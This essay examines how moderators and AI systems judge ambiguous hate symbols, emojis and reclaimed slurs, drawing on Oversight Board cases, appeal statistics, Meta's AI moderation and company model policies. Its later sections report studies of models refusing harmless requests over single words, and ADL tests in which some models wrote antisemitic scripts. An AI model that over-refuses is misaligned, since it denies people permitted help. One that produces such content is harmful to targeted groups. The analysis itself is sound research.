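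This matters more as detection improves. Blurring the pictures and then increasing the contrast raised GPT-4o's detection rate from about 3% to 70%, and Q16's from 21% to 82%. The researchers also trained a classifier that judged 94% of its test pictures correctly, but its harmless examples were things like digits, apples and chairs, so training would not have taught it that a swastika could be religious. The models are old now, and there seems to be no published test of the strongest 2026 models on pictures like these.

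### Two posts that Meta left up

Even simple coded hate can get past moderation. The Oversight Board's *Emojis Targeting Black People*, a decision published on 10 February 2026, concerns two posts from May 2025 that used a very familiar insult.

In Brazil, a Facebook user posted a scene from the film *The Hangover* in which two men argue over who owns a monkey. Text added to the scene labeled the men "Barcelona" and "Real Madrid" and referred to boys rising to prominence in Brazilian football. The caption was a single monkey emoji. Twelve people reported the post. Rival fans had compared Black Brazilian players to monkeys before, and both Meta and the Board concluded that this post did the same.

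The second post was a comment on an Instagram video from Ireland in which the video's maker condemned teenagers for shouting a racist slur at a Black woman. The commenter wanted the situation to "blow up" and looked forward to having fun in the street with "all the [monkey emojis]". Sixty-two people reported the comment.

Meta's classifiers flagged both posts as possible violations but took no action. One classified the Brazilian post as harmless. The software couldn't confidently identify the language of the Irish comment, which was in English. Meta didn't prioritise the users' reports for human review, so nobody looked at the posts until the users appealed. Human reviewers then left both up. Because of a fault in Meta's tools, someone who didn't know Portuguese had made the initial assessment of the Brazilian post. Meta removed the posts in July 2025, after the Board had selected them.

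Meta already knew the code in these cases. Its public rule names the comparison of Black people to apes, and its internal guidance lists the monkey and banana emojis as possible examples. Meta also instructed reviewers to consider the whole post and the comments around it. It told the Board that its classifiers concentrate on explicit violations to avoid wrongful removals. That is a fair reason not to delete every monkey emoji, but it makes the classifiers easier to evade by using emojis instead of words. The Board cited a 2020 study of tweets to footballers that found more than 3,000 explicitly abusive messages. Of these, 56% were racist, and 29% of the racist ones used emojis.

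Meta has since added language models as a second opinion, mainly on posts already flagged for removal. They weren't used in these two cases and probably couldn't have helped, because nobody had flagged either post. Used this way, the models can prevent harmless posts from being removed but can't catch hateful ones that the first system missed.

The Oversight Board asked Meta to audit the training data for its hateful-conduct systems and to regularly add examples of emoji use in all languages, including new hateful uses. It wanted the data to suit each region and posts to reach reviewers who know the language and the area. It also asked Meta to co-ordinate its work against hateful campaigns and to monitor emojis before, during and just after major sporting events such as the World Cup.

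Meta answered in an April 2026 update to its *Emojis Targeting Black People Bundle* (2025). It promised to implement the recommendations on training data and sporting events in full, and said it already did enough about campaigns. It also said it generally updates the training data every day, using reports from users. The Board had asked for detailed results from a first audit, but Meta promised only to consider how to share "relevant insights" confidentially, which is much less than "in full" suggests.

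*The Hidden Language of Harm* (2025) notes that models may miss offensive uses of an emoji that appear after their last training update. Daily updates should help with this, but only if the new data is labeled correctly. Meta trains its classifiers on human-reviewed reports, and here the reviewers were wrong. If either post had entered the training data before July 2025, it would probably have taught the classifier that this use of the monkey emoji was harmless.

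### The risk of acting word by word

CyberWell, a nonprofit that campaigns against online antisemitism, wanted Meta to pay attention to more codes. In *CyberWell Policy Recommendations*, Cohen Montemayor (2025) told the Board that people use "juice" because it sounds like "Jews", and "tiny hat" because of the skullcap observant Jewish men wear. The submission also lists nine emojis: the juice box, nose, money-mouth face, pig, rat, monkey and three devilish or monstrous faces.

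Some hostile uses of innocent-looking symbols are hard to dispute. When a Jewish influencer posted a family photograph for the Jewish New Year, two people replied with a rat and a devil. But most people who post a juice-box emoji mean juice. If one in 1,000 of these emojis were antisemitic, a platform that removed them all would be wrong 999 times. Wrongful removals can also harm the group under attack. *Decoding Islamophobic Discourse* (2025) reports that extremists use "abdul", part of many Muslim names, as a code, so a filter for that word would delete posts by and about Muslims.

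CyberWell asks Meta to flag and remove particular combinations of emojis and keywords, rather than single words, and to read an isolated emoji in a comment together with the post above it. The second request is clearly right. The first is riskier, because innocent posts can contain the same combinations. "Juice" and "Jewish" appear together in posts about kosher grape juice for Passover, and a pig next to a Star of David may illustrate a question about dietary law. Cohen Montemayor gives examples of abuse but no figures for harmless posts with the same combinations. Meta would need those figures before removing posts automatically. Until then, it could send the matches to reviewers.

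The language of the post matters too. CyberWell says the monkey emoji often appears in antisemitic posts in Arabic, where some users allude to a passage in the Quran, but rarely in antisemitic posts in English. If a global rule were based on the Arabic pattern, most of the English posts it flagged would be innocent.

### The same emoji under two photographs

Suppose two people each comment with a single monkey emoji, one under a zoo's photograph of a chimpanzee and the other under a photograph of a Black footballer after a defeat. A judge that receives only the comments can't tell them apart, so the platform has to supply the photographs and captions.

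The emoji has an obvious subject in the zoo photograph, but in the footballer's photograph the only thing it could describe may be the footballer. The judge should still look for another explanation, such as a club mascot that is a monkey, or a teammate repeating a joke the player made with the emoji in his own caption. The exact emoji matters too, since people often use the monkey covering its eyes to express embarrassment, for example about a missed penalty. In the Oversight Board's sample of popular posts, people also used monkey emojis to condemn racism, and some users who appeared to be Black used them humorously about themselves.

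Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 10,000 monkey emojis under zoo photographs is abusive, compared with 60% of those under photographs of Black players after a defeat. Suppose also that a laughing face is four times as common in abusive monkey-emoji comments as in harmless ones. Adding one raises the chance of abuse to only about one in 2,500 under a zoo photograph, but to about 86% under a player's photograph (the odds rise from 3 to 2 to 6 to 1). If a platform considered a wrongful removal three times as bad as a miss, it would need to be 75% certain of abuse, so it would remove the comment under the player's photograph only if it included the laughing face. A sudden flood of monkey emojis from strangers would be further evidence of abuse, unless they were all responding to the same harmless joke.

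The zoo photograph doesn't make every comment under it harmless, either. If someone tags a Black player there and adds a monkey emoji, the emoji now refers to the player. A judge that had learned to treat comments under zoo photographs as harmless would miss the insult.

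## What do appeals show about wrongful removals?

When a platform misreads a symbol and removes a post, the author usually knows what the symbol meant and can appeal. Appeals are therefore some of the best public evidence about wrongful removals. But many authors never appeal, and reviewers sometimes repeat the original mistake, so the share of appeals that succeed can differ greatly from the share of removals that were wrong.

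### From the first appeal to an outside review

A Facebook or Instagram user first asks Meta to review the removal. Meta's median time for deciding such appeals in the EU was under an hour in the first half of 2025, according to its *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). A user who loses may be able to appeal to the Oversight Board, which takes very few cases. Meta must follow the Board's ruling on the post itself, but not its wider recommendations. In its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta reported that it would implement, or explore the feasibility of implementing, 80% of the 326 recommendations it had answered. That figure combines recommendations Meta agreed to implement with those it agreed only to explore.

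The EU's Digital Services Act also lets users appeal to a certified dispute body that is independent of the platform. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, accepts cases about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest, and takes 65 days on average to decide them, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). Its staff check whether the platform followed its own rules. The platform has to engage in good faith but doesn't have to accept the result. In one case, TikTok suspended a Romanian user's account for hate speech. The Centre found that the user's post didn't degrade anyone from a protected group, and TikTok reported that it had carried out the decision.

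An appeal over a context-dependent symbol is most useful when the user can explain what the first reviewer missed, for example that a swastika was for Diwali. In October 2025 the European Commission made a preliminary finding that Meta's appeals process made it difficult for users to explain their disagreement or supply evidence, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Meta disagreed and said it had already changed the process to comply with the law, as reported in The Irish Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to police illegal content online* (2025).

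### What Meta's figures count

The table covers removals in the EU from January to June 2025. The Instagram figures come from Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025). Meta's "hateful conduct" policy covers slurs and racist emojis, while its "dangerous organisations" policy covers designated symbols such as the Kolovrat.

| | Facebook, hateful conduct | Instagram, hateful conduct | Facebook, dangerous organisations | Instagram, dangerous organisations |
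|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removals | 923,388 | 1,443,511 | 511,211 | 395,163 |
| Share removed by software | 49% | 89% | 71% | 44% |
| Appeals against removal | 197,216 | 217,371 | 86,075 | 54,840 |
| Posts restored after appeal | 22,804 | 34,975 | 35,083 | 28,663 |
| Restored, per 100 appeals | 12 | 16 | 41 | 52 |
| Restored, per 100 removals | 2.5 | 2.4 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

The last two rows are approximate, because some appeals and restorations concern posts that Meta removed before January. Meta doesn't break any of these figures down by symbol. It would count a wrongly removed drawing of the Odal rune in the same total as removed posts praising a terrorist group.

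Appeals succeeded about three times as often under the dangerous organisations policy as under the hateful conduct policy. Meta may make more mistakes under the first policy, people who post insults may be quicker to appeal when they have no case, or reviewers may find it harder to recognise a harmless slur than a harmless news report about a terrorist group. Across all kinds of content and accounts, platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that EU users appealed internally in the first two years of the Digital Services Act, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

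### Why an overturn rate isn't an error rate

An overturn rate is the share of reviewed decisions that the reviewer reverses. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts and 2,000 of the removals are wrong, an error rate of 20%. If users appeal 10% of the wrong removals and 2% of the 8,000 correct ones, the platform receives 200 appeals of the first kind and 160 of the second, or 360 in total. A perfect reviewer would restore 200 of the 360 posts, an overturn rate of 56%.

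The overturn rate can also be lower than the error rate. If 2,000 of 10,000 removals are wrong, and 2% of the wrongly removed authors appeal while 10% of the others do, a perfect reviewer gets 840 appeals and overturns 40 removals. The overturn rate is then under 5%, although 20% of the removals were wrong. If *e* is the error rate, *w* the share of wrongly removed authors who appeal and *r* the share of rightly removed authors who appeal, a perfect reviewer's overturn rate is *ew* / (*ew* + (1 − *e*)*r*). It equals the error rate only if *w* and *r* are the same, or if every removal is right or every removal is wrong. Meta doesn't publish *w* or *r*, and couldn't calculate them without knowing which removals were wrong.

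Real reviewers also make mistakes. A second reviewer often has the same instructions as the first and may see the same fragment of the post, as probably happened with the Argentine poem. Suppose the second reviewer repeats 60% of the first reviewer's mistakes. In the first example, the platform then restores 80 of the 360 appealed posts, or 22%. This is close to the true error rate only by coincidence. Of the 2,000 wronged authors, 1,920 still don't have their posts back.

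Authors' appeals also provide no evidence about hateful posts that stay up, since nobody appeals when their own post is left up. People who report a post can ask for another review if Meta leaves it up. On Facebook they made 1.9 million such requests in the same six months, across all policies, and Meta removed content in about 10% of those cases. But these reviews can catch a hateful post only if someone recognises its meaning and reports it, which is less likely for a coded symbol.

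### What an independent reviewer found

Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026. The table shows cases in which its staff saw the content.

| Type of dispute | Reviewed | Overturned | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed as hate speech | 77 | 35 | 45% |
| Removed under rules on dangerous organisations | 36 | 22 | 61% |
| Left up after a hate-speech report: all platforms | 1,433 | 1,006 | 70% |
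| Left up: TikTok | 291 | 242 | 83% |
| Left up: Instagram | 565 | 418 | 74% |
| Left up: Facebook | 385 | 235 | 61% |
| Left up: YouTube | 192 | 111 | 58% |

Across all policies, the Centre overturned 49% of TikTok's removals, 55% of Facebook's and 47% of Instagram's. It doesn't break down hate-speech removals by platform or separate symbols from other content.

Seventy-seven disputes are very few compared with the roughly 415,000 appeals Meta received over hateful-conduct removals in half a year. Even if they were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 57%. They weren't random, because each came from someone who cared enough to take the removal to an outside body. Still, the result shows that independent reviewers can disagree with platforms about many of the removals that reach them.

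The 70% figure for posts left up has a similar problem. Three civil society organisations brought more than 1,000 of the reviewed disputes about these posts, presumably after looking for clear violations. The Slovak group digiQ won 84% of its cases and the Polish group NEVER AGAIN won 64%. TikTok's higher rate could therefore reflect which groups reported which posts, as well as how TikTok moderates. But a thousand confirmed failures matter whatever the rate. For example, the Centre overturned Meta's decision in all 20 cases it had reviewed about Instagram comments posted around a Champions League match in March 2026. Many of the disputes about that match concerned comparisons of Black players to monkeys.

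The Centre's totals can also mislead, because it often rules for the user without seeing the post. If a platform doesn't supply the content within 30 days, the Centre may make a "default decision" in the user's favour, which doesn't show that the platform judged the content wrongly. It made 7,378 of these, 72% of all its decisions. Users won about 88% of cases when default decisions are included, but 59% of the cases that somebody reviewed.

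Winning an appeal may also change little. The civil society cases produced more than 1,000 decisions, but the Centre knew of only a handful that platforms had carried out.

### Checking removals that nobody appealed

A platform can avoid the bias in appeals by taking a random sample of removed posts and having people judge them again. Meta uses this method to calculate its "enforcement precision", the share of removals that were correct. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that two people may label an item, and a third decides when they disagree. Social Media Today quoted the first results, for the third quarter of 2025, as more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Both have since been above 90%.

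Meta also reported that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. Both figures can be right because they have different denominators. If people publish 100,000 posts and Meta removes 900, 90 of them wrongly, it has wrongly removed 0.09% of posts, but 10% of its removals are wrong. The 10% figure is more useful to someone whose post has disappeared, because the 0.09% figure mainly reflects how few posts Meta removes.

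Precision also gives some idea of how many mistakes appeals miss. If 9% of Facebook's hateful-conduct removals in the EU were wrong, Facebook would have made about 83,000 wrongful removals there in the first half of 2025, compared with 22,804 restorations after appeal. The 9% is an assumption based on Meta's worldwide figure for all policies.

Sampling doesn't catch mistakes that the people labeling the sample share with the original moderator. If both misread a reclaimed word in the same way, the labelers will count the removal as correct.

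### One Arabic post, five reviews

The Oversight Board's *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022) shows how this can happen. In November 2021, an Instagram account about queer Arab culture posted ten pictures of Arabic words used to insult effeminate men. The caption, in Arabic and English, said that the author had been abused with one of the words, didn't condone using them as insults, and wanted "to reclaim [the] power of such hurtful terms".

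Five moderators reviewed the post in turn:

1. After a report for nudity, the first left it up.
2. After a report for sexual solicitation, the second removed it as hate speech.
3. The author appealed, and the third restored it.
4. After a new report for hate speech, the fourth removed it again.
5. The author appealed again, and the fifth upheld the removal.

All five moderators spoke fluent Arabic. Meta couldn't explain the mistakes because moderators don't record their reasons. It restored the post only after an employee happened to notice the removal and filled in an internal form. The Board pointed out that this is much less likely to happen for posts that aren't in English, or that come from communities with few members on Meta's staff.

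Appeal statistics would presumably count this post as one successful appeal and one failed appeal, though both removals were wrong. Adding more labellers might not help either, because a tie-breaker improves the labels only for posts that most reviewers read correctly. If 60% of moderators would misjudge a post, as three of these five did, a single labeller would wrongly approve its removal 60% of the time, and a majority of three independent labellers would do so about 65% of the time.

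The Board found that the post clearly fell under Meta's exceptions for using slurs in an empowering way and for raising awareness of them. It also criticised Instagram for removing all ten pictures over one alleged violation. Meta said at the time that it couldn't remove just one picture from such a post, but it could by the time of the Argentine poem in 2025.

In four recommendations, the Board asked Meta to translate its internal guidance for moderators into Arabic and to explain publicly how it creates, enforces and audits its lists of slurs for each "market", a combination of countries and languages. Meta refused to translate the guidance, arguing in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post Containing Pictures of Derogatory Words* that all its reviewers were fluent in English and that translations could lag behind frequent changes. This is a fair point about consistency, but it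 doesn't address the Board's concern that guidance built around English may fit Arabic badly.

Meta says that before it adds a slur to a list, its regional teams collect and assess at least 50 posts containing the word, and that it reviews each list once a year. A sample of 50 may be enough to tell a mostly abusive word from a mostly harmless one, but it is too small to measure a rare use. Meta also wrote that when context is lacking and no exception applies, "we err towards considering the content violating", so authors can have permitted posts removed because the context is missing.

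The clearest practical change came after the Board selected the case but before it ruled. Meta audited one of the words and removed it from its general Arabic list, but kept it on the list for the Maghreb, in north-west Africa. It's hard to say whether this reduced wrongful removals. The Board noted that Meta's accuracy checks didn't separately measure how well the company distinguished reclaimed slurs from abuse.

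### The rule on "shaheed"

The Board's March 2024 opinion on "shaheed" dealt with a mistake in the rule itself, so reviewers who followed the rule carefully would have repeated the mistake. The Arabic word often means "martyr", but people also use it for someone who dies in an accident or as the victim of a crime, and it can be a personal name. Meta treated it as praise whenever it referred to someone on the company's list of dangerous individuals, even in a news report. Meta believed the word led to more removals than any other single word or phrase on its platforms. The company had begun an internal review in 2020 but reached no agreement, so it asked the Board for advice.

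The Board concluded that the ban restricted far too much speech, particularly by Arabic speakers and Muslims. It recommended removing a post that called a listed person "shaheed" only if the post broke another rule or contained a sign of violence: a picture of a weapon; a statement of intent to carry or use one, or of support for doing so; or a reference to an attack that Meta has listed. Even then, the Board said, Meta should still allow news reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation.

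Meta accepted this approach in July 2024, after its own early tests suggested it would still catch the most harmful posts. The new rule is harder for an AI judge to apply than a word filter, but it depends on things the judge can look for. A weapon in the picture still isn't proof of praise, since a news photograph of a militant's funeral may well include one.

Removals could fall because Meta was leaving up more news reports or more praise for killers, so a fall alone wouldn't show that the change had worked. To find out, Meta would need people to review random samples of posts containing the word, both removed and left up, from before and after the change.

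### Do some communities lose more posts?

In the Arabic case, the Board argued that good overall accuracy isn't enough, and that Meta must also consider the effects on particular marginalised groups. Meta's public figures can't be used to compare those groups with users overall. The closest figure in its EU reports is the "automation overturn rate" for each language, which is the share of automated removals that Meta later reverses.

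In the first half of 2025, these rates ranged from 5.9% (Slovenian) to 24.7% (Maltese) on Facebook, and from 6.1% (Spanish) to 22.1% (Danish) on Instagram. Italian had one of the highest rates on Facebook (23.1%) but one of the lowest on Instagram (6.6%), so the rates probably don't mainly reflect how well Meta's software understands each language. They also cover every policy, so a language with more nudity cases could have a higher rate even if the software handled its slurs perfectly. Meta calls the measure "directionally approximate" because some restored posts had not been removed by mistake, and some mistaken removals are never reversed.

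Platforms can also have a low rate and still miss a lot of hate. Facebook's rate for Slovak was 9.8%, well below its rate for Italian, yet most of digiQ's successful disputes concerned hate speech in Slovak that platforms had left up. Language is a poor proxy for community, since a gay Italian reclaiming a slur and an Italian using it as an insult fall in the same row of the table.

### Meta's move to language models

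In March 2026 Meta announced that it would rely less on outside moderators, such as those from Accenture, and more on advanced AI (Bloomberg, *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI*, 2026). The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* summarises a Financial Times report that language models had already taken over about half of the requests for human review, and that Meta planned to pass 90% for some kinds of content by the end of the year. Drecksler (2026) reported that Meta had cut its EU moderators from about 7,700 to 5,900 by August.

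The models learned partly from human reviewers' earlier decisions on appeals, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. The two appeals over the Arabic post, for example, would have given a model opposite decisions on the same words to learn from.

Meta says that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations. If the tests were fair, the systems reduced both wrongful removals and missed violations, which a platform can't do just by becoming stricter or more lenient. But the 13% is relative to the number of human mistakes, so many wrongful removals could remain. If human moderators were wrong in 9,000 of 100,000 removals, a 13% cut would leave 7,830 wrongful removals. With 10% more correct removals as well, the share of removals that were correct would rise from 91% to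 about 93%.

The average could also hide worse results on symbols. Suppose humans make 1,000 mistakes, 50 of them about context-dependent symbols. If the new system makes 870 mistakes, 100 of them about symbols, it makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but twice as many about symbols. Meta's statement gives no figures by language or policy, so we can't rule this out.

Some Meta employees reported similar results to the Guardian in November 2026, saying that the AI systems had trouble with nuance, especially outside English, and took down posts that should have stayed up (Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). They also described "skeleton teams", some about half their former size, and said it had become harder to reach anyone who could correct a mistake. If so, a drop in successful appeals could mean that fewer people are available to grant them.

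The employees' accounts and Meta's test results may both be accurate. Staff who handle difficult complaints see the failures, while an average includes millions of easy decisions. Staff also have an interest in keeping human moderators, and Meta has an interest in showing that the change works. bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that the monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. However, the group can record only the cases it hears about, and its count isn't specific to hateful content.

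In August 2026, India's government asked Meta not to let AI remove posts without human review, according to unnamed sources in Business Standard's *Need a human touch* (2026). One official said that Meta's software had removed a government department's Facebook post about the extradition of "pro-Khalistan" fugitives (supporters of an independent Sikh state) because it contained that term. If so, the software mistook a mention of the movement for support. The officials also said that Meta's AI was trained to detect only "static" keywords. That doesn't match Meta's account of its newer models, so an older filter may have removed the post.

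The official said a human reviewer would have prevented the error. That is probably true of an extradition notice, which almost anyone could tell was not separatist propaganda. Human review offers less protection for a post like the one about Arabic slurs, which three fluent speakers judged to be hate speech despite a caption explaining its purpose.

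## What should a model do when the meaning stays unclear?

When an AI judge has read everything available and still can't tell what a symbol means, it needs a default rule. Meta's default is to remove the post. Its policy on dangerous organisations requires users who report on, discuss or condemn a banned group to "clearly indicate their intent".

### Removing or leaving up by default

Meta has reasons for this default. It can't investigate the motives behind every unclear post, and if it left up every symbol posted without a caption, neo-Nazis could post theirs freely by leaving captions out. A symbol can also do harm without words. In its decision on the three symbol posts, the Oversight Board warned that extremists can rally around hate symbols and use them to find and recruit like-minded people while avoiding moderation.

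But people often leave a symbol unexplained because they see nothing to explain. A Hindu family that shares a photograph of the swastika on its doorstep with relatives has no reason to add that it isn't a Nazi symbol, while a neo-Nazi who knows the rule has a motive to add a line about ancient heritage. Meta's default therefore removes some innocent people's posts and leaves up those of extremists who write careful captions.

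By contrast, the UN Human Rights Committee, which the Board quoted, tells states to generally treat flags, signs and banners as legitimate expression, even when they recall a painful past. States may restrict them in exceptional cases, where a symbol is "directly and predominantly associated with incitement" to discrimination, hostility or violence. This guidance concerns peaceful assemblies and doesn't bind companies, but the Board assesses Meta against human rights law. It would be hard to argue that an Odal rune on its own meets the Committee's test for restriction.

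Leaving unclear posts up can also cause harm. The hateful ones stay online until someone recognises and reports them, and the people they target may see them before then.

Which default does less harm depends on what share of the unclear posts are hateful. If 10% are, then by the threshold given earlier, removing them all is better only if the platform considers a miss more than nine times as bad as a wrongful removal. If 60% are, removal is better unless the platform considers a wrongful removal at least one and a half times as bad as a miss. Meta hasn't published these shares, but its three groups of symbols are a rough substitute. Removal by default is reasonable for the notorious symbols in the first group but much harder to defend for the third, where harmless uses are common.

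### Responses between removal and approval

A platform doesn't have to choose between these two extremes.

| Response | When it fits | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the author before deciding | The answer could settle the case and nobody is in danger | Delay, and a dishonest author can lie |
| Inviting the author to add context | The post lacks a caption that would make its purpose clear | Members of minorities have to keep explaining their own customs |
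| Warning label | The post has value but may distress viewers, such as a historical photograph of a Nazi rally | A label on a Diwali photograph would itself suggest that something is wrong with it |
| Reduced distribution | Most of the harm would come from strangers seeing the post | The author may never find out, and so can't appeal |
| Removal without a penalty | The post is probably hateful but the author's intent is unproven | The post is lost, and an extremist can simply try again |
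| Referral to someone with local knowledge | The case depends on what people in one place or community mean by the symbol | Time and money |

There is little evidence that these responses work. In the symbols case, the Board invited all three users to submit a statement and none did. One of them was the artist who drew the Odal rune. Meta and the Board both considered that post acceptable, so a platform shouldn't treat silence as a sign of guilt.

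More people explain their posts when it is easy to do so. Meta began letting users choose a reason when they appealed a removal for hate speech, and the Oversight Board reported that about eight in ten did so in February 2024. A third of those said the post was a joke and a fifth said they were raising awareness. This shows that people will give reasons, but not that the reasons were true or helped reviewers decide correctly.

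Some evidence on labels and reduced distribution comes from Reddit, which "quarantines" certain forums by putting them behind a warning screen and excluding them from search results and recommendations. *Quarantined!* (Chandrasekharan et al., 2022) found that this cut the number of newcomers to two hostile forums by about 80% and 58%, but existing members used as much racist and misogynistic language as before. Quarantine seems to limit who sees hateful material without changing the people who post it. However, these were whole forums with a known character, and the effects might be different for a single ambiguous post.

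A minority of the Board preferred to reduce the Kolovrat post's distribution, but that would have changed little because hardly anyone had seen the post. Reducing distribution matters more for a widely viewed post, such as the drawing of the Odal rune.

Meta already removes some posts without giving the user a strike, but its enforcement data are not detailed enough to show whether these users repeat the behaviour or whether many of them were innocent. The Chicago residents' reading of gang gestures gives better support for referring unclear cases to a reviewer. But the mistakes over the Arabic post showed that the reviewer needs to know the community as well as the language.

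A milder response can also make a judge's exact probability estimate less important. Let *p* again be the probability that a post is hateful, *R* the cost of wrongly removing it and *L* the cost of wrongly leaving it up. Suppose reduced distribution costs an innocent author a fraction *a* of what removal would, and leaves a fraction *b* of a hateful post's harm in place. It is then the cheapest of the three options when

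*aR* / ((1 − *b*)*L*) < *p* / (1 − *p*) < (1 − *a*)*R* / (*bL*)

This range exists only if *a* + *b* is less than 1, so a measure that badly hurts innocent authors and barely limits hateful posts is never worth using.

In the earlier example of a rune with a slogan and a weapon, two judges put the chance of hate at 76% and 51%, so they reached opposite verdicts. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that *a* is 0.2, *b* is 0.4, and wrongful removal is still three times as bad as a miss. Reduced distribution then has the lowest expected harm for any probability of hate between 50% and about 86%, so both judges would choose it.

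### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their assistants

An assistant can ask the person who wants the symbol to clarify, which a platform's judge often cannot do. The assistant can also help with part of a request.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, bars hateful content aimed at protected groups, including "slurs, insults, and any language that demeans or dehumanizes". It allows objective references to such content in critical, analytical or educational contexts. In one example, a user asks for a piece of extremist propaganda and an explanation of why it is harmful. The approved answer quotes a line from an antisemitic leaflet, labels it propaganda and explains how it dehumanises people. A related rule forbids praising or aiding extremist agendas that promote violence.

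OpenAI also tells its models to assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous and at least one reasonable reading is acceptable. Neither users nor app developers can switch off this rule or the one on hateful content, because both have the highest level of authority. For example, a developer who makes a writing app for gay novelists can't exempt it from the hateful content rule. Whether the app can use a slur in a friendly way therefore depends on whether the model treats that use as hateful content.

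The version quoted here dates from October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe updates in December 2025 and August 2026 but mention no change to the rules on hateful content. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec is partly a target and that OpenAI's models don't yet fully follow it. It also notes that an assistant rarely knows a user's full situation or what the user will do with the answer.

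Anthropic relies more on the model's judgment. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues say Claude should avoid needlessly assuming bad intent or judging a request harmful because of "superficial features rather than careful consideration". They suggest that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that works best for all of them. They also don't want Claude to write highly discriminatory jokes. If Claude helps with only part of a task, it should say so rather than quietly do a worse job.

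The two companies seem to differ on when a model should ask questions. Askell and colleagues want Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. OpenAI says in its rules on illicit behaviour that a model should never ask about a user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse. If someone asks for the volume of a spherical bomb, the model should calculate it without asking whether the person plans to build one.

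These positions can be reconciled. Assistants should mostly ask how a symbol will be used, not what the user's motives are, and only when the answer would change what they produce. "Are you a neo-Nazi?" is a useless question, because a neo-Nazi can say no and everyone else will feel accused. "Which tradition is the card for?" helps the assistant draw the right symbol whatever the user's motives are.

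### Refusals set off by a word

Assistants also refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program. According to *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026), slurs and sexual terms rank highest among the single words that lead models to refuse harmless requests.

This sensitivity to words isn't much of a safeguard either. When the researchers replaced the most sensitive word in harmful prompts, the models refused less often, and their answers became slightly more harmful (by at most 0.04 on a guard model's measure). Someone with bad intentions can rephrase to avoid a word that a novelist or historian may need.

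*Which Words a Model Fears* and *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) both cover small open-weight models. The second paper traces wrongful refusals partly to harmless wording inside harmful training examples. A model that learns to refuse "Design a T-shirt with a swastika for our rally" might become more likely to refuse other requests containing "Design a T-shirt with". The researchers found that wrongly refused requests were closer to such harmless phrases in the models' internal representations than accepted requests were. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), models trained to open with a stock refusal reacted more strongly to isolated risky words than models trained only to give reasons.

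Needless refusals can even stop a model from working as a moderator. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) reports that five open models refused between 40% and 74% of the time when prompts asked for an offensiveness rating but didn't insist on an answer. The models were old, including Llama 2, and the strongest assistants of 2026 probably do much better. But a moderation system built on models like these would need a plan for posts they decline to rate.

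### What the ADL's AI Index tested

Assistants also make the opposite mistake. ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) describes more than 25,000 chats that the ADL ran with six models between August and October 2025 for its AI Index. The chats covered anti-Jewish, anti-Zionist and extremist narratives, and included survey questions, open-ended prompts, longer conversations, document summaries and pictures. On average, the models did best on survey questions and worst on summaries, and they tended to struggle most with extremist material. Some wrote video scripts that blamed economic collapses on "Jewish-controlled central banks".

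Claude scored 80 out of 100, ChatGPT 57, DeepSeek 50, Gemini 49, Llama 31 and Grok 21, according to JNS's *'Early enough' to stop artificial intelligence from having social media's Jew-hatred problem*. In one test, researchers asked the models to summarize an article denying the Holocaust and write talking points to support it. Models scored higher if they refused and explained why.

That is a sensible way to grade a request for Holocaust-denial talking points, but it is less clearly right for a plain summary. OpenAI lets its models summarise or translate sensitive text that a user supplies, partly because moderators and researchers need this, so a neutral summary could follow OpenAI's rules and still lose points with the ADL. Some of the gap between models may therefore reflect different policies rather than a failure to recognise antisemitism.

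The ADL also does not describe any test of harmless uses of symbols, so a high score is evidence that a model resists hateful narratives but not that it can tell a Diwali decoration from a Nazi flag.

The scores may not carry over to other languages. The Jerusalem Post's *ADL: World's top AI platforms ignore or deny antisemitism in Persian* reports that, in a later ADL study, every chatbot tested was worse at identifying and rejecting antisemitism in Persian than in English. Coded references can get past video generators too. JNS's *Despite safeguards, AI video tools produce Jew-hatred, violent content, ADL says* describes a generated clip of a white man with a rifle outside a mosque, saying "Hello brother". A victim of the Christchurch attack had said those words to the gunman. A filter might well allow the greeting on its own, but the rifle and the mosque should have raised suspicion.

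### Three requests

Suppose a user asks for a Jain wedding card with a swastika. The assistant should make it, using the Jain form of the symbol with its dots and crescent. Nearly everyone who asks for this will be planning a wedding, and the rare troll gains very little from a Jain emblem. The assistant doesn't need to warn about Nazism. If the user mentions that many guests won't know the symbol, the assistant could offer a line explaining its meaning. The answer would change if the user wanted the swastika tilted in a white disc with SS bolts beside it, or planned to send the card to a Jewish family to frighten them.

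The second user is writing a story and wants a dialogue in which two gay friends greet each other with a slur. A defensible response is to write the scene with the slur and make the friends' affection clear. The assistant doesn't need to ask whether the user is gay, since straight novelists write gay characters too. Anthropic recognises the value of creative work on difficult themes, so its guidance supports this response fairly well. OpenAI's guidance is less clear. It bans hateful content that targets a group, including slurs, and its stated exceptions are for critical, analytical or educational contexts, not fiction. But friends joking with each other aren't targeting a group. If a model leaves the word out, it should tell the user so that they can put it back. The answer would change if the slur had a real target, for example if the user planned to send the lines to a gay classmate.

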